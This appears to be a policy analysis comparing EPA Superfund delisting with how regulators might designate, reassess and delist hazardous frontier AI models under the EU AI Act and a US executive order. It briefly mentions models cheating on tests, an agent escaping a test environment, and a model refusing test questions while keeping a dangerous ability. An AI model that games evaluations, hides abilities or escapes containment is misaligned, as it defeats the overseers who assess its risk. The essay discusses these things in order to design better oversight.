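EPA can delete a site from the National Priorities List when no further response is appropriate. Under the National Contingency Plan, the regulation that contains the scoring system, this can be because the polluters or EPA have finished the necessary work, or because an investigation has found no significant threat. The state must agree, and EPA must publish its intention to delete the site, accept comments for at least 30 days and answer the significant ones. EPA's *Federal Register Notice* mentions an early proposal, from March 1986, to delete eight sites. By 2022 the agency had deleted about 450, while more than 1,300 remained on the list.

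EPA doesn't have to recalculate a site's score before deleting it from the list. The score helped the agency decide whether to investigate, and by then the investigation has produced much better information. If a deleted site has a significant new release, EPA must put it back on the list, also without rescoring it.

A deleted site may still contain waste, because EPA sometimes leaves it in the ground under a protective cap and then has to review the site at least every five years. Deletion means that the agency has nothing more to do for now, though most neighbours would probably assume it means more.

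### Reassessment and court review in the EU

If the European Commission designates a model under the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act, the provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment. Under Article 52, the request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation. The Commission must take the request into account but doesn't have to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

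Suppose the Commission designates a model on 1 March, partly because it misread a test result. The provider can't use reassessment to correct the error, because the misreading isn't a new reason. It would have to go to the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, generally within two months. If the provider retrains the model in April and removes the ability that worried the Commission, it has a new reason but can't ask for a reassessment until 1 September.

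The six-month wait protects the Commission from repeated requests after small updates, but it seems long for a model that has changed substantially. A better rule might allow an earlier request if an independent tester confirmed that the model no longer had the relevant ability.

The reassessment clause covers only models that the Commission has designated under Annex XIII. Article 52 has no such procedure for a model that entered the category by passing the compute threshold. The provider can argue at the time of notification that the model is an exception, but the model may not fall behind the most advanced ones until a year or two later.

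A provider that goes to court normally has to comply with its duties in the meantime, unless the judges suspend the decision. EU judges look for clear errors, but they generally don't replace the Commission's view of a complex technical question with their own. In 2022, for example, the General Court annulled the classification of certain titanium dioxide powders as a suspected carcinogen because the EU's scientific advisers had made a clear error in assessing a key study. The ruling came nearly three years after the classification was published. As in Indianapolis, the challengers could point to a specific mistake in a published assessment. A provider might find this harder under Annex XIII, because the criteria have no weights and the Commission could defend almost any balance between them.

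### Independent assessors for the NSA's test

To contest a designation under US Executive Order 14409, a developer would first have to find out what the test was. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some technical details should stay classified, but argues that officials should publish the kinds of capability that trigger designation, the standard of evidence and the process by which the NSA's director decides. This would give a developer specific points to contest. The problem is more extreme in the June export controls on Anthropic's models, which Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts".

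The Federation of American Scientists published a proposal by Mingyan Liu on 9 October 2026 that would keep the test secret but bring in other people to run it. Liu objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no experts outside the government can catch its mistakes.

It isn't unusual for one agency to both write a test and apply it. The EPA wrote the Hazard Ranking System and uses it to list sites. But the EPA publishes its rules and scores, and a court can overturn its decisions. If the NSA can't allow that kind of public review, it has a much stronger reason to let someone else apply the test.

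Liu would give the work to federally funded research and development centres, non-profit institutions that do research for government agencies under long-term contracts. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), which reprints the memo, sets out the procedure:

1. The officials named in the order set the classified benchmarks, as they do now.
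2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns it to a research centre.
3. The centre tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps full logs.
4. It sends the sponsoring agency a classified report on whether the model "exceeds threshold" or "does not exceed threshold" for each standard, or whether the result is "undetermined".
5. The NSA's director reads the report and decides whether to designate the model.

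The "undetermined" result is useful because a test may not support either answer, for instance if the model cheated on it. But the memo doesn't explain what the director should do with an undetermined result. A director who treated it as a pass would reward developers for submitting models that are hard to test.

The memo suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. Its forecast is that the centres would start with 15 to 30 evaluations a year, so each would cost very roughly $0.7 million to $3.3 million once the programme was running. The work would need 38 to 58 full-time staff, less than 1 per cent of the 6,053 staff-years that Congress allows the Defense Department to buy from such centres. Liu presents the staffing figures as a very general estimate and wants the department to prepare a formal one. Even double the estimated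 cost would be small compared with the damage a serious cyberattack could do.

Delay is a bigger problem. The memo concedes that adding an assessor would take longer, and the government's early access lasts at most 30 days. The memo's precedent is FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors test a service and officials make the final decision. FedRAMP (2025) reports that it had to assign nearly all of its staff to clearing a backlog. It then cut its final review to less than 30 days, but that review is only one stage of the process. An AI programme that worked at the same speed could use up the whole access period before the director saw a report. The centres would need staff and secure computers ready before each model arrived.

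The proposal would make the centres more independent of developers than of the government. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so an AI company couldn't become an important customer and then expect a favourable result. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would assign and fund the work. The NSA also sponsors one of the four centres the memo recommends, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. A centre might hesitate to contradict the agency that renews its contract. The memo acknowledges that the centres are "not perfectly insulated" but argues that they would still be a significant improvement.

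These checks would probably discourage a director from designating a model for political reasons, because the director would have to overrule a centre's written report, and congressional committees with access to secret material could ask why. However, the centres would test models against the government's benchmark, so they couldn't correct a benchmark that measured the wrong abilities. Outsiders also wouldn't learn when the director had overruled a centre. The NSA could fix part of this by publishing how many times a year the director overruled a centre, which would reveal nothing about the test.

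The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes instead that Congress give the lead role in evaluation to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. CAISI is a civilian agency, so it would be more independent of the NSA than a defence contractor. Liu answers that CAISI has too little money to test enough models within 30 days and is not a national security agency. Congress could solve the funding problem, and CAISI's lack of national security status matters mainly if the whole benchmark has to stay classified.

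### What the White House accord's auditors would check

The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 promised to hire external auditors. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of checks. Companies would have internal controls to monitor models for dangers such as hacking, an internal team to make sure those controls work, an external auditor to assess them, and an independent board committee to receive reports from the team and the auditor.

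According to CNA (2026), the companies and the administration agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

The auditors could therefore start work a month before the minimum standards are due. Until the standards exist, an auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but not whether those procedures are good enough. The companies also plan to meet regularly to set standards, so they would help write the rules their auditors use to judge them.

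An auditor might find, for example, that a company's monitoring system missed an agent that had broken out of a test environment. Such findings would be useful, since OpenAI overlooked several warnings before the Hugging Face attack, and they could be evidence for a designation. But the accord's audits can't replace a check on the designation itself. The published commitments don't make the auditor responsible for deciding whether a model is hazardous or should be a covered frontier model, or for checking whether the NSA has applied its threshold consistently. They also don't give developers a way to appeal.

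The value of that evidence will depend on who the auditors are and whether anyone outside the company sees their reports. Crowell & Moring notes that California has passed laws creating a process to validate AI auditors, which might at least exclude unqualified ones.

### When a changed model needs a new review

A developer can change an AI model every few weeks, and a customer can connect it to new tools in an afternoon, changing what it can do. A regulator can't fully review every change. If a developer released an update every month and each review took 30 days, its model would be under review almost all year. Six companies releasing monthly updates would need 72 reviews a year, more than twice the upper figure in Liu's plan.

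The regulator could instead require a short set of tests after every update, with a full review only if the results changed substantially. It would have to decide what counts as substantial. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on AISI's simulated network, up from 3 of 10 for the older version, but a gain at least that large would occur by chance nearly one time in five if the two versions were equally capable. The newer version's first success on a second simulation is a better reason for a full review, because it shows an ability that testers had not seen before.

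The amount of further training is a less reliable trigger. The EU's one-third rule for modified models is useful for deciding who is responsible, but a developer can improve a model's hacking skills with far less computation, so a regulator that used the same threshold would miss important changes.

New tools need a different approach because customers attach many of them without telling anyone. The regulator could test each model from the start with the tools that a capable user would probably add, such as a web browser and the ability to run code. It would then need to review the model again only when the developer offered a new kind of access, such as control of laboratory equipment or permission to spend money.

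A few other events should also trigger a review:

- a serious incident involving the model
- the discovery of a reliable way around its safeguards, if the designation depends on risk
- the theft of the model's files or a plan to publish them

If a developer plans to publish the files, the review should come first.

Even an unchanged model needs to be reassessed eventually, because users find better ways to get results from it. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI already provide for continued assessment after a model is in use, CIO Dive reports. Liu's memo recommends re-evaluating the trusted partners periodically, but its five steps for testing models end with the director's decision.

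Between reviews, a designation should probably carry over to later versions of a model until the developer shows that the hazard is gone. Otherwise, a developer could escape its duties by releasing a trivial update under a new name. A decision *not* to designate a model should lapse after a significant change, because the regulator hasn't tested the changed model. Treating the two decisions differently is reasonable because the developer controls the updates and has most of the evidence about them.

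### What removal from a list could mean

A regulator might withdraw a model's designation because it was a mistake, or because the developer has since retrained the model and the dangerous ability is gone. In the second case, a lower test score is not enough evidence, since the model may have learned to refuse the test questions while keeping the ability. Testers should try to bring the ability back, for example by briefly retraining the model on relevant material. If the ability returns quickly, the developer has added a safeguard rather than removed the ability, and a regime based on hazard should keep the model on the list.

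The risk from a model can fall even if the model itself doesn't change. Suppose a regulator designates a model because it can exploit a flaw in widely used software, and every major user then fixes the flaw. The model can still write the same attack, but the attack no longer works on most targets. A regulator could reasonably withdraw the designation if the model had no other dangerous abilities. A model can leave the EU category by falling behind its competitors, but that is a poor reason to withdraw a designation, because the model's abilities haven't changed.

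A developer can also retire a closed model by ending access and securing or destroying its files, which is the nearest equivalent to cleaning up a Superfund site.

Open models have no equivalent, since nobody can recall their files. EPA's rule allows a listing to be deleted when no further response is appropriate. A regulator that copied it might remove an open model soon after its release, when the danger could be greatest. It would be better to end any developer duties that no longer serve a purpose but keep the model on the list as a warning. Hospitals, banks and software companies would then know that attackers could have a copy, and which of its abilities to defend against.
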